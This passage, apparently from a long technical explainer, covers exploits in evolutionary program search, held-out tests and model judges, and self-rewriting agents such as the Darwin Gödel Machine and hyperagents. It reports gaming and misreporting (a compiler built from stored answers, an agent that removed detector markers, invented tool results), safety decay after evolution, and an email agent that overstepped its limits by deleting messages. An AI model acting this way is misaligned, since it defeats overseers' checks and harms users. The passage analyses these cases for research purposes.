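and a computer can add, subtract and multiply fractions without rounding. The search itself can still use fast approximate arithmetic. If the final packing has overlaps of at most a billionth, subtracting a billionth from every radius removes them all and lowers the score by only 0.000000026.

Running the whole search in exact arithmetic would usually be too slow. Squaring a fraction roughly doubles its number of digits, so ten squarings in a row make it about 1,000 times as long.

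Exact values at separate points also leave the function unchecked between them. *Interval arithmetic* computes a range that is certain to contain every value of a function over an interval of inputs, so it would catch a function that is zero at every test point and negative in between. But the range is often too wide, which can cause false alarms. For x² − x + 0.3 between 0 and 1, the method treats x² and x as if they varied independently and returns a range from −0.7 to 1.3, although the function never falls below 0.05. Splitting the interval into 25 equal pieces proves that the function is positive, but takes 25 times the work.

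A proof checker gives stronger protection, because it accepts a program only with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. But someone has to write a complete specification, and the search has to find a proof as well as a program. The candidate must also not be able to edit the theorem being proved or add assumptions, since a contradictory assumption can prove anything. The theorem should be kept in a protected file, and the evaluator should check which assumptions each proof uses.

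### Fresh and held-out tests

A program that has memorised its tests will fail on new ones. For the packing problem, the evaluator could create new sets of items in every generation. Programs being compared should face the same sets, because otherwise some will win by getting easier ones. The evaluator must then rescore programs from earlier generations, which takes extra computing time, and it needs a reliable way to work out the correct answers.

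Held-out tests take less computation because they are needed only at the end. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used them to measure how far coding agents' visible test results can be trusted. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. Another 93 held-out tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test may do both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests.

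Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps differed widely. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with reference programs over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in reference program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero, and longer searches didn't reliably close them.

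Three of the programs show what the gap can mean.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

Both compilers came from the same search. For the first, the agent had run the test programs through an ordinary compiler in advance and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The search selected the first compiler over the genuine one because it passed more visible tests. Using new tests during the search would have prevented this, but a program could still have passed them by secretly calling the ordinary compiler each time. Preventing that would also require keeping the ordinary compiler off the test machine.

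The database's features worked separately but not together, which was a failure rather than a deliberate exploit. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were much more common than deliberate cheating, but they count any positive gap as reward hacking. The gap therefore gives many false alarms when used to detect exploits, although they don't report a rate. It also misses exploits that work on every input, because these do equally well on both sets of tests.

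Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set reduced the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, perhaps because the agents couldn't get the features to work together even when visible tests required it.

### How a held-out test wears out

A test is held out only while its scores have no influence on the search. Picking the best of many held-out scores already inflates the result. Repeatedly using the scores to choose parents is worse, because the search can then produce programs that match the test's answers using only the scores.

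Suppose a held-out test has 500 yes-or-no questions, always in the same order. A candidate program ignores the questions and answers from a stored list of 500 random guesses, so it gets about 250 right. Each mutation flips one guess, and selection keeps the change if the score goes up. Once the search has tried flipping every guess, the program answers all 500 questions correctly, although neither it nor the mutation operator ever had access to the answers. On 500 new questions, it would get about 250 right.

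Real mutations rarely affect one question at a time, so real tests become unreliable more slowly. Revealing only whether a program passed some threshold slows the process further but doesn't stop it. The user can also leak information without meaning to. If the user changes the evaluator and starts another run because of a poor held-out result, the held-out test has influenced that run, and the final result needs a new held-out test. Users therefore need several unused sets of tests, which can be expensive when people have to write them.

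### Inspection by other models

A language model can look for flaws in an evaluator before a run begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an AlphaEvolve interface in which users first try out their setup and look at the scores and pictures it produces. A critique agent then scans the setup for patterns that have led to reward hacking before. One scan takes little compute compared with the thousands of model calls in a full run.

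The critique agent was good at finding common flaws, but exploits still emerged often. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to do well, it was often cheating. Users typically ran a short experiment, looked at the results and restarted with a revised setup. The study covered 11 mathematicians and more than 2,300 experiments, but it was qualitative and didn't measure how many flaws the agent missed or reported wrongly.

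During the run, Vesper has a second agent read each program after its evaluation and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the 26-circle problem, using two runs per condition and the same number of tokens per run. The table gives the average number of candidates and the best valid score from either run.

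| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

For the runs without inspection, Ishibashi and colleagues ignored scores above 3 when they picked the best result. They claim that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but the best score was the same with this cutoff alone, and the inspected runs produced 25 per cent fewer candidates. Inspection should be more useful on problems where nobody knows the highest possible score.

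No impossible score passed the inspector, so it seems to have caught the crudest exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report checking its decisions by hand, so it is unknown how often it raised false alarms or missed subtler exploits. They also conclude that stronger models exploit evaluators more often. The inspector was itself GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and might have overlooked exploits by the same model, but that model produced no impossible scores without inspection either. The difference in how often the models exploit the evaluator therefore looks real, at least for these two models on this task.

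EvilGenie, a benchmark that Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld introduced in 2025, gives agents programming problems and the opportunity to tamper with the tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, model judges detected reward hacking on it better than held-out tests did. This is plausible, since a judge can find a stored answer in the code, while a failed held-out test could equally come from an ordinary bug. Zhao and colleagues don't give rates of false alarms or misses for this comparison. They do cite GPT-5.2's detection rate on TRACE, a 2026 collection of 517 records of agents' work covering 54 kinds of exploit, which was only 63 per cent.

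When a judge decides which programs survive, selection also favours programs that fool it. Suppose a run produces 26 exploits, about as many as Vesper flagged per run with the stronger model, and the judge catches each with a probability of 95 per cent. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is 74 per cent. With a detection rate of 63 per cent, about ten would get through. An exploit that gets through may have the highest score in the population and produce many children. If nine in ten of them inherit whatever fooled the judge, the judge misses 90 per cent of the exploits in that lineage instead of 5 per cent. The judge's error rate on a fixed set of examples therefore understates its error rate during a search.

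Showing the judge's reasons to the model that writes the programs would make this worse, because the model could then revise an exploit until it passed. Removing comments before inspection takes away one easy way to mislead the judge. A different judge, used only on the finalists, is harder to fool because the search could not adapt to it. Like a held-out test, it loses this advantage if the user keeps rerunning the search until a finalist passes.

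### Repairing a search after an exploit

The cache programs are a real example of a repair. Their scores of 95.6 were suspiciously close to the score with no tokens dropped, so Poudel and colleagues recorded which tokens the programs kept. The programs had kept all of them, and the researchers then saw from the code which step was missing. They added the check on the number of tokens, restored the step in both programs and tested them again, and the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

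The same exploit reappeared in a later run of 1,500 iterations, so that run's evaluator can't have been enforcing the check. Developers could guard against this by saving every exploit as a permanent test and confirming that the evaluator still rejects them all whenever they change it or set up a new run.

Poudel and colleagues discarded the exploit that won the later run and reported an earlier, genuine program instead. They don't report rerunning the search or removing the exploit's descendants. A full repair would include both, as in this invented lineage:

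| Program | Parent | Change | Old score | Score with the new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 70 | 70 |
| B | A | Drops the step that limits tokens | 95.6 | Invalid |
| C | B | Adjusts a weight | 95.6 | Invalid |
| D | B | Restores the step and improves the ranking of tokens | 71 | 71 |

The user first rescores every stored program, not just the winner. This removes B and C but keeps D, which descends from B but no longer contains the exploit. Deleting all of B's descendants would be quicker if tests were slow, but it would lose D.

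Rescoring can't bring back legitimate programs that B and C pushed out of the population. To recover them, the user has to restart the search, with the new check, from a copy of the population saved before B appeared. In the later run, the exploit took the lead at iteration 1,264, so restarting just before it would have meant repeating about 240 iterations. The researchers had allowed seven days for the whole run, so this would have taken roughly one more day. One island had also changed protected code much earlier and would have had to restart from an earlier copy. The winner of the new search then needs a held-out test that wasn't used to find or fix the exploit.

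## Agents that rewrite their own code

The searches described so far improve a program that the user wants, such as a packing rule or a method for multiplying matrices. A search can also change the code of a coding agent, and each new version of the agent can then write the next changes. If the changes make the agent a better programmer, they may also make it better at changing its own code.

A self-rewriting agent could change its scaffold (the code around its language model), the model's weights and its *improvement procedure*. The improvement procedure determines how the agent looks for changes to itself, for instance which test results it examines and what it asks the model to fix. ThetaEvolve changes the weights during a search, but self-rewriting agents have mostly changed their scaffolds, and sometimes their improvement procedures, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

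### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter kind of self-modification in 2003. His Gödel machine may change any part of its own software, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

Schmidhuber summarises the design in *2006* (2007), a short history of AI. The machine starts with axioms, formal statements that describe its hardware, its software and whatever is known about its environment. The user chooses its *utility function*, such as the total reward the machine can expect in the future. A proof searcher works through pairs of a program and a possible proof. When it finds a valid proof that the program would rewrite the machine in a way that increases utility, the machine runs that program. The rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

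According to *Gödel Machines*, every such rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum as a hill climber can. The proof has to show that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search for another. But the guarantee covers only improvements whose value can be proved, and it depends on the axioms being correct.

Such proofs are not feasible for a modern agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. Even a seemingly useful tool, such as one for running tests, may confuse the agent in a setup it wasn't designed for, because the tool's effect depends on how the language model was trained and what tasks it gets. A proof would need axioms that describe how billions of weights respond to the new tool. Finding a proof is also difficult, because 100 steps with ten options at each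 step give 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Schmidhuber's search method is theoretically optimal if constant factors are ignored, but those factors can be far too large for any real computer.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argues that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. The argument is convincing only for rewrites that come with a proof. Programmers often find useful changes by trying them out, and a machine can do the same if it gives up the guarantee that each change will be useful.

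### Improving the improver

Eric Zelikman and three colleagues took this approach in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). STOP works on an *improver*, a program that uses a language model to improve another program, given a way to score it. A simple improver might use the model to generate ten new versions, score them all and return the best.

An improver is also a program, so it can work on its own code:

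I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L).

Here I(t) is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û is the *meta-utility*, which scores an improver by how well it improves other programs. For example, if the current improver raises the scores of two test programs from 40 and 60 to 50 and 66, its average result is 58. It then receives its own code, with the goal of raising that average. A new improver that raises the same two programs to 56 and 68 averages 62, so it replaces the current one for the next round.

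Zelikman and colleagues assume that an improver that is good at improving ordinary programs will also be good at improving itself, and that choosing the best improver for a single round will work well over several. Either assumption could be false. The first would fail, for example, if an improver were excellent at speeding up numerical code but poor at rewriting prompts, which may make up much of its own code.

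The improver can read the source code of the meta-utility. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced this code with an English description, the improver found non-trivial improvements less often. The code probably describes the goal more precisely.

STOP changes the improvement procedure and tests it on separate programs. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison introduced in 2025, removes that separation. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits SICA as the first fully self-referential coding agent, meaning that the agent making the changes is also the one being changed. SICA solves programming tasks and edits its own entire Python codebase, so a better file editor can help with both.

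Zhang and colleagues classify SICA as hill climbing. Their own system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), instead keeps an archive that includes lower-scoring versions.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM began with one simple coding agent that had a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least when modifying itself. The search then made 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel.

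Each cycle starts with the choice of a parent. Agent i has a weight of

w(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α(i) − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n(i)),

where α(i) is the share of benchmark tasks it solved and n(i) is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Like ShinkaEvolve's rule, this favours agents with high scores and few children. In an invented archive of three agents, this gives:

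| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5 | 0.008 | 2% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 71% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 27% |

The search picks B much more often than C, although C has the higher score. Once B also has four working children, its chance falls to 33 per cent and C's rises to 62 per cent. Broken children don't count, so a high-scoring parent keeps its full selection weight if all its children are broken.

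Next, the system looks for something to improve. In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analysed the parent's test logs, although they write that the parent does this itself. o1 received the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt at a task, the parent's answer, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It listed possible improvements, chose one and described it as a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers write to each other. The prompt asked for a general improvement rather than a fix for that task.

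The parent then treats this request as an ordinary programming task, except that the code it changes is a copy of its own. Some of the resulting changes were sensible ones that a human engineer might also have thought of. One successful change made the agent check its answer before submitting it. If the answer was empty or changed only test files, the agent reset the repository and tried again, up to three attempts in total. Another change let it view selected lines instead of a whole file. Later agents wrote several solutions and had a model choose the best.

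The search could have learned the answers to its own benchmark from the private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers, but they may have missed a subtle case.

The child then goes through tests in stages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, it first attempts ten tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. If it solves more than 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and is among the two best agents in the archive, it gets another 140.

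Finally, the system archives every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About 41 of the 80 children met this standard on SWE-bench. All of them could become parents later, so the DGM does *open-ended search*, which is meant to keep producing new and useful variants without a fixed target.

The DGM couldn't edit its language model or the rules for its archive and for choosing parents. The benchmark and the instructions for o1 were fixed too. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code to produce a new model, but didn't try this because training takes so much computation.

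They also point out that Python can express any computable process, so the DGM could potentially build any computable machine. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that if the model, the code repositories and the feedback are fixed, one unchanging program could simulate the entire process, including every edit and every archived agent. Self-modification may make an agent faster or more reliable, but it doesn't extend what programs with those resources can compute.

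### What the 2025 runs achieved

In the 2025 experiments, the DGM's best agent raised the score on SWE-bench from 20 to 50 per cent. On a subset of 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran three weaker versions of the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
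| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, which scored 51 per cent on the same 200 tasks. A 30-point rise on 200 tasks is far too large to be noise.

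On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2 per cent of the tasks and the best evolved agent 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points, down from 24 on the smaller test. Gains usually shrink like this when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores on a small set of tasks. The full benchmark also includes the tasks used in the search, so the gain on unseen tasks was probably slightly smaller still.

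The most informative comparison is with a version of the DGM that still archives new agents but has the starting agent write every change. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the DGM's 30. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require an agent that improves itself, although self-modification seems to have added the other 11 points.

The archive seems to matter too. The winning agent's lineage on SWE-bench includes two drops in score, at iterations 4 and 56, which a hill climber would have rejected. The version that always built on the best agent finished about ten points behind the DGM. Zhang and colleagues designed this version to imitate SICA's method, but it isn't SICA, so the result is better evidence about the selection rule than about SICA.

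A single run of the DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs without self-modification or without the archive had the same number of iterations but cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs of the DGM only on Polyglot, where testing costs far less. Three runs there averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the version without self-modification varies about as much between runs, the DGM's ten-point advantage over it on Polyglot is unlikely to be luck, but there is less evidence on SWE-bench.

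### Other models and the decline of SWE-bench

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an improved scaffold is useful with any language model or only with the one it evolved with. They put other models into the starting agents and the best evolved agents.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
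| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, full | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, full | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, full | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. They clearly do on SWE-bench, although o3-mini gained only a third as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, the two Claude models gained little more than a point, perhaps because the changes evolved there mostly helped o3-mini with difficulties that the Claude models didn't have.

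The evolved agents were also tested on each other's benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved only from 20 to 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench. SWE-bench may have led to more general improvements because its tasks often require changes to several files in a large project.

SWE-bench has since lost much of its standing. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this subset and concluded that it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per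 cent of them (about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Any fixes the model remembered would affect the DGM's absolute scores more than the difference between its agents, because the starting agent and the best evolved agent used the same model. But an agent that makes several attempts has more chances to recall a known fix, so memory could still account for part of the gain. The improvement on Polyglot by the agent evolved on SWE-bench is harder to explain by memory.

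### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM chooses parents mainly by their own scores, but an agent can be good at solving tasks and bad at producing better agents. In 2025 a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this problem by looking at an agent's descendants. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a *clade*, a notion the group traces to Julian Huxley. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes how the system combines the results of an agent's whole clade into a measure called clade-level metaproductivity.

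The system uses *Thompson sampling* to decide which agent to build on. It represents its uncertainty about each clade's true success rate as a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution and picks the clade with the highest value. Suppose one clade has passed 60 of 100 tests and another 3 of 6. If every success rate was equally plausible before testing, the second clade is picked about 30 per cent of the time, because its true rate is still very uncertain after only six tests. If the second clade had passed 30 of 60, it would be picked only about 11 per cent of the time. The search therefore still tries clades with few tests, but rarely picks them once the evidence is clearly against them.

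The group also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true metaproductivity of every agent could simulate a Gödel machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes the measure as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. A real search can only estimate metaproductivity from the descendants produced so far. This estimate may be too low for a promising agent whose first few descendants happened to perform poorly, and a new agent has no descendants to base an estimate on.

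The DGM is also limited because each child inherits code from only one parent. If one lineage evolves a better file editor and another evolves a way to check its answers, neither gets the other's improvement unless it evolves the same thing independently. Group-Evolving Agents, a 2026 system by Zhaotian Weng and colleagues, evolves agents that share experience with one another. This could spread useful ideas between lineages, much as crossover does, but it could also make the lineages more alike, as frequent exchange between islands does.

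Some agents change themselves during a task instead of in a separate search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* gives the example of Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a software problem. This avoids a two-week search, but the agent has less time to find out whether a new tool helps.

### Hyperagents

The DGM is based on the assumption that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because both are programming tasks, but an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the DGM's fixed instructions for finding improvements as a bottleneck. Those instructions were written for coding, and the agent can't change them.

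A *hyperagent* is a single editable program containing a *task agent*, which solves the user's problem, and a *meta agent*, which changes the program, including its own code. The first meta agent gets little more than the location of earlier test results, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It can then build its own procedure for deciding what to change.

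| Part | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that solves tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Instructions for finding improvements | Fixed | Editable |
| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two tasks at once. In the first, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In the second, it had to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's goal was to walk during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations.

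| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM with its coding instructions | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The hyperagents did significantly better than every version except the last. They can therefore find on their own roughly what a person would otherwise have to write for each new field, but there is no firm evidence that they improve on it. On Polyglot they did about as well as the original DGM, and their score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent.

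The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Always answering "accept" in that format would score far above zero if the conference had accepted a substantial share of the papers. Part of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from learning to use the required format.

The meta agents evolved to keep records of past scores, store notes on which changes had worked, and plan larger changes early in a run and safer ones near the end. In one case, the task agent had come to accept 99 per cent of papers and was right only 49 per cent of the time. A check written by the meta agent detected the imbalance, and a correction raised accuracy to 63 per cent.

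In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the hyperagents came up with a version of a standard rule that adds a bonus for agents with few children. With these rules, the median test score over both tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule written by people. None of these differences was statistically significant.

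### Better at tasks or better at improving

A rising benchmark score doesn't show that a system is getting better at improving itself. Suppose a fixed improvement procedure finds a useful change in one attempt out of ten, and each useful change adds two points. After 80 attempts the score will have risen by about 16 points, although the procedure is no better. Progress may also slow even as the procedure gets better, because the easy improvements have run out.

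To tell the two apart, researchers can take an early and a late version of the improvement procedure and give both the same starting agent, a new task and the same number of attempts. *Hyperagents* measures the result as

imp@k = (test score of the best agent after k attempts) − (test score of the starting agent),

where the procedure itself stays fixed for all k attempts. The search picks the best agent using separate validation tasks.

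Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, a task the hyperagents hadn't worked on before. They carried over the evolved task agent, the evolved meta agent, both or neither, and allowed 50 attempts.

| Carried over | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
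| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that the improvement procedure itself got better. The evolved meta agent did well in all five runs even when it started with the original task agent, so better code for predicting paper decisions can't explain the result. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM had a median gain of zero.

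The gain is less impressive than it looks because the starting agent again scored zero for using the wrong format. A meta agent that had learned to check for formatting errors would get a large part of the gain from that alone. In a longer comparison, where the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference wasn't significant. What the hyperagents had learned clearly saved time, but it may not have led to better graders in the end.

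Agents given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computation. An evolved meta agent can make many more model calls per attempt than the original, limited only by a timeout. A fairer test would give both the same budget in tokens or dollars. Zhang and colleagues leave this for future work.

The DGM offers weaker evidence of the same kind. About 51 per cent of its new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent wrote every change. This suggests that evolved agents made fewer mistakes when modifying code. But the figure was also 32.5 per cent for the version without an archive, even though its agents modified themselves.

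Researchers would need to compare more than two versions of the meta agent to show that improvement is accelerating. They could save a copy every 25 iterations and test each one on the same new tasks with the same budget. If the gains grew with each copy, the improvements would be building on one another, but if they rose once and then levelled off, the system would have found only a few useful techniques. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown acceleration, and they report that progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

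## Safety risks of open-ended self-modification

An agent that edits its own code can also change the parts that keep it safe or let people check its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this in an experiment meant to make its agents more reliable.

### The experiment on invented tool use

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up its tool use, writing out a command and a result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log it listed six tests that had supposedly all passed in 0.001 seconds. Such text stays in the agent's context, and Sakana AI's announcement of the system, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes how the agent later treated its changes as having passed their tests.

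Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did not invent tool use. They ran every agent on three SWE-bench tasks and scored each task from 0 to 2. An agent earned one point if its log showed no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in all its calls to the model. The scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated these log entries would copy the markers too, so markers in the model's own text revealed invented tool use. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

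The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67, which equals five of the six possible points if no partial points are given. Its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting the model's account of a tool call when no tool had run. This keeps false test results out of the context, but the model may still invent them.

Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. The second replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, so the detector found nothing, although the underlying problem remained. In the diff, the change looks like routine cleanup, and a comment explains the new format.

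A search can therefore favour an agent that disables a detector over one that reduces the problem, even when neither can read the detector's code. Zhang and colleagues say such cases were more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no rates. They also describe only one run, which isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen. The diff is not evidence of a motive either, since an innocent clean-up could have produced the same lines.

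Three tasks are also weak evidence of how well agent 96's repair works. If an agent invents tool use in 30 per cent of tasks, and the tasks are independent, it has a 34 per cent chance of producing three clean logs. Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because an agent that invents tool use in one task is likely to do so in others. That may be true of the starting agent, but a partial repair could work on some tasks and fail on others.

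### Losing what the score doesn't measure

Selection protects only the properties that affect the score. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files, but no benchmark task tests whether it does. If each accepted change has a 2 per cent chance of removing this step and nothing restores it, the step has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 changes. If asking also slows the agent down or makes it fail some tasks, selection will speed up the loss.

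In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of decay in several existing systems. In two of their experiments, an agent improved at ordinary programming while its model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers gave it requests for harmful code before and after the improvement.

| What evolved | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Harmful requests fulfilled after |
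|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of strategies, over three rounds on SWE-bench | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds on a set of small coding problems | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The workflow experiment resembles the DGM more closely, because a search rewrote the code that calls the model and kept the version with the best test results. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, asked for three independent solutions and combined them in a final step that favoured detailed answers. In one case, this step chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

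This design alone could explain much of the drop. If each attempt refuses 36.3 per cent of the time and the final step picks any answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts were independent, that would happen 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the measured 5.6. But the researchers used a setting with little randomness, so the three attempts probably agreed more often than independent ones would, and something else may have contributed. The DGM's later agents also write several solutions and have a model choose between them, so they could refuse less often for the same reason.

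In the memory experiment, the agent had no stored strategies in its prompt before evolution, so the result can't separate the effect of what the agent had learned from the effect of adding a lot of coding advice to a prompt. A comparison with advice written by people would settle this. Either way, the agent refused far less often after evolution than before, and its coding score would not have shown the change.

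Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When Shao and colleagues trained two models on tasks the models had made up, safety declined steadily over 200 steps. They report such declines even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent remained stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to offer refunds too freely, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

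### Safeguards the agent can edit

Unmeasured properties decay because the score doesn't depend on them, but the markers disappeared because removing them raised the score. Any monitor whose reports lower an agent's score creates an incentive to disable it. If the monitor depends on code the agent can change, disabling it may take only one edit, while fixing the fault it reports may take many.

A system can also lose a safeguard when it rewrites text for its own use. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites a report about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent managing a user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that shortens it dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent then started deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The case is evidence that such safeguards are fragile,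 but not that evolution removes them, because no selection took place.

### More changes than people can read

People can review a search the size of the DGM's. At 20 minutes per change, reading all 80 changes takes about 27 hours, spread over a two-week run. Reading 10,000 changes would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. Reading only the changes that led to the final agent is much quicker, and agent 114's lineage had just two changes. But by then all the other agents have also run, and any of them could have done damage.

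The number of changes a system makes to itself understates how hard it is to oversee, because each change may depend on many earlier ones. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes and colleagues argue that people can guide an open-ended system only if they at least partly understand what it produces, and that this gets harder as its products become more complex. They define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products novel and can learn from them. A system that nobody can follow would no longer be open-ended for people, so they see understanding as necessary for usefulness as well as safety.

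That is a good reason to build systems that explain themselves, but it doesn't protect against systems that don't. A benchmark-guided search can keep raising its score long after people stop understanding the code, and the company running it may still find the results useful.

The evidence that changes outpace human review is weaker than the evidence of decay. Sheth and colleagues cite another report in which OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the researchers who developed hyperagents warn that such systems could evolve faster than people can verify them. This is a prediction, since their experiments ran with limited resources and under human oversight.

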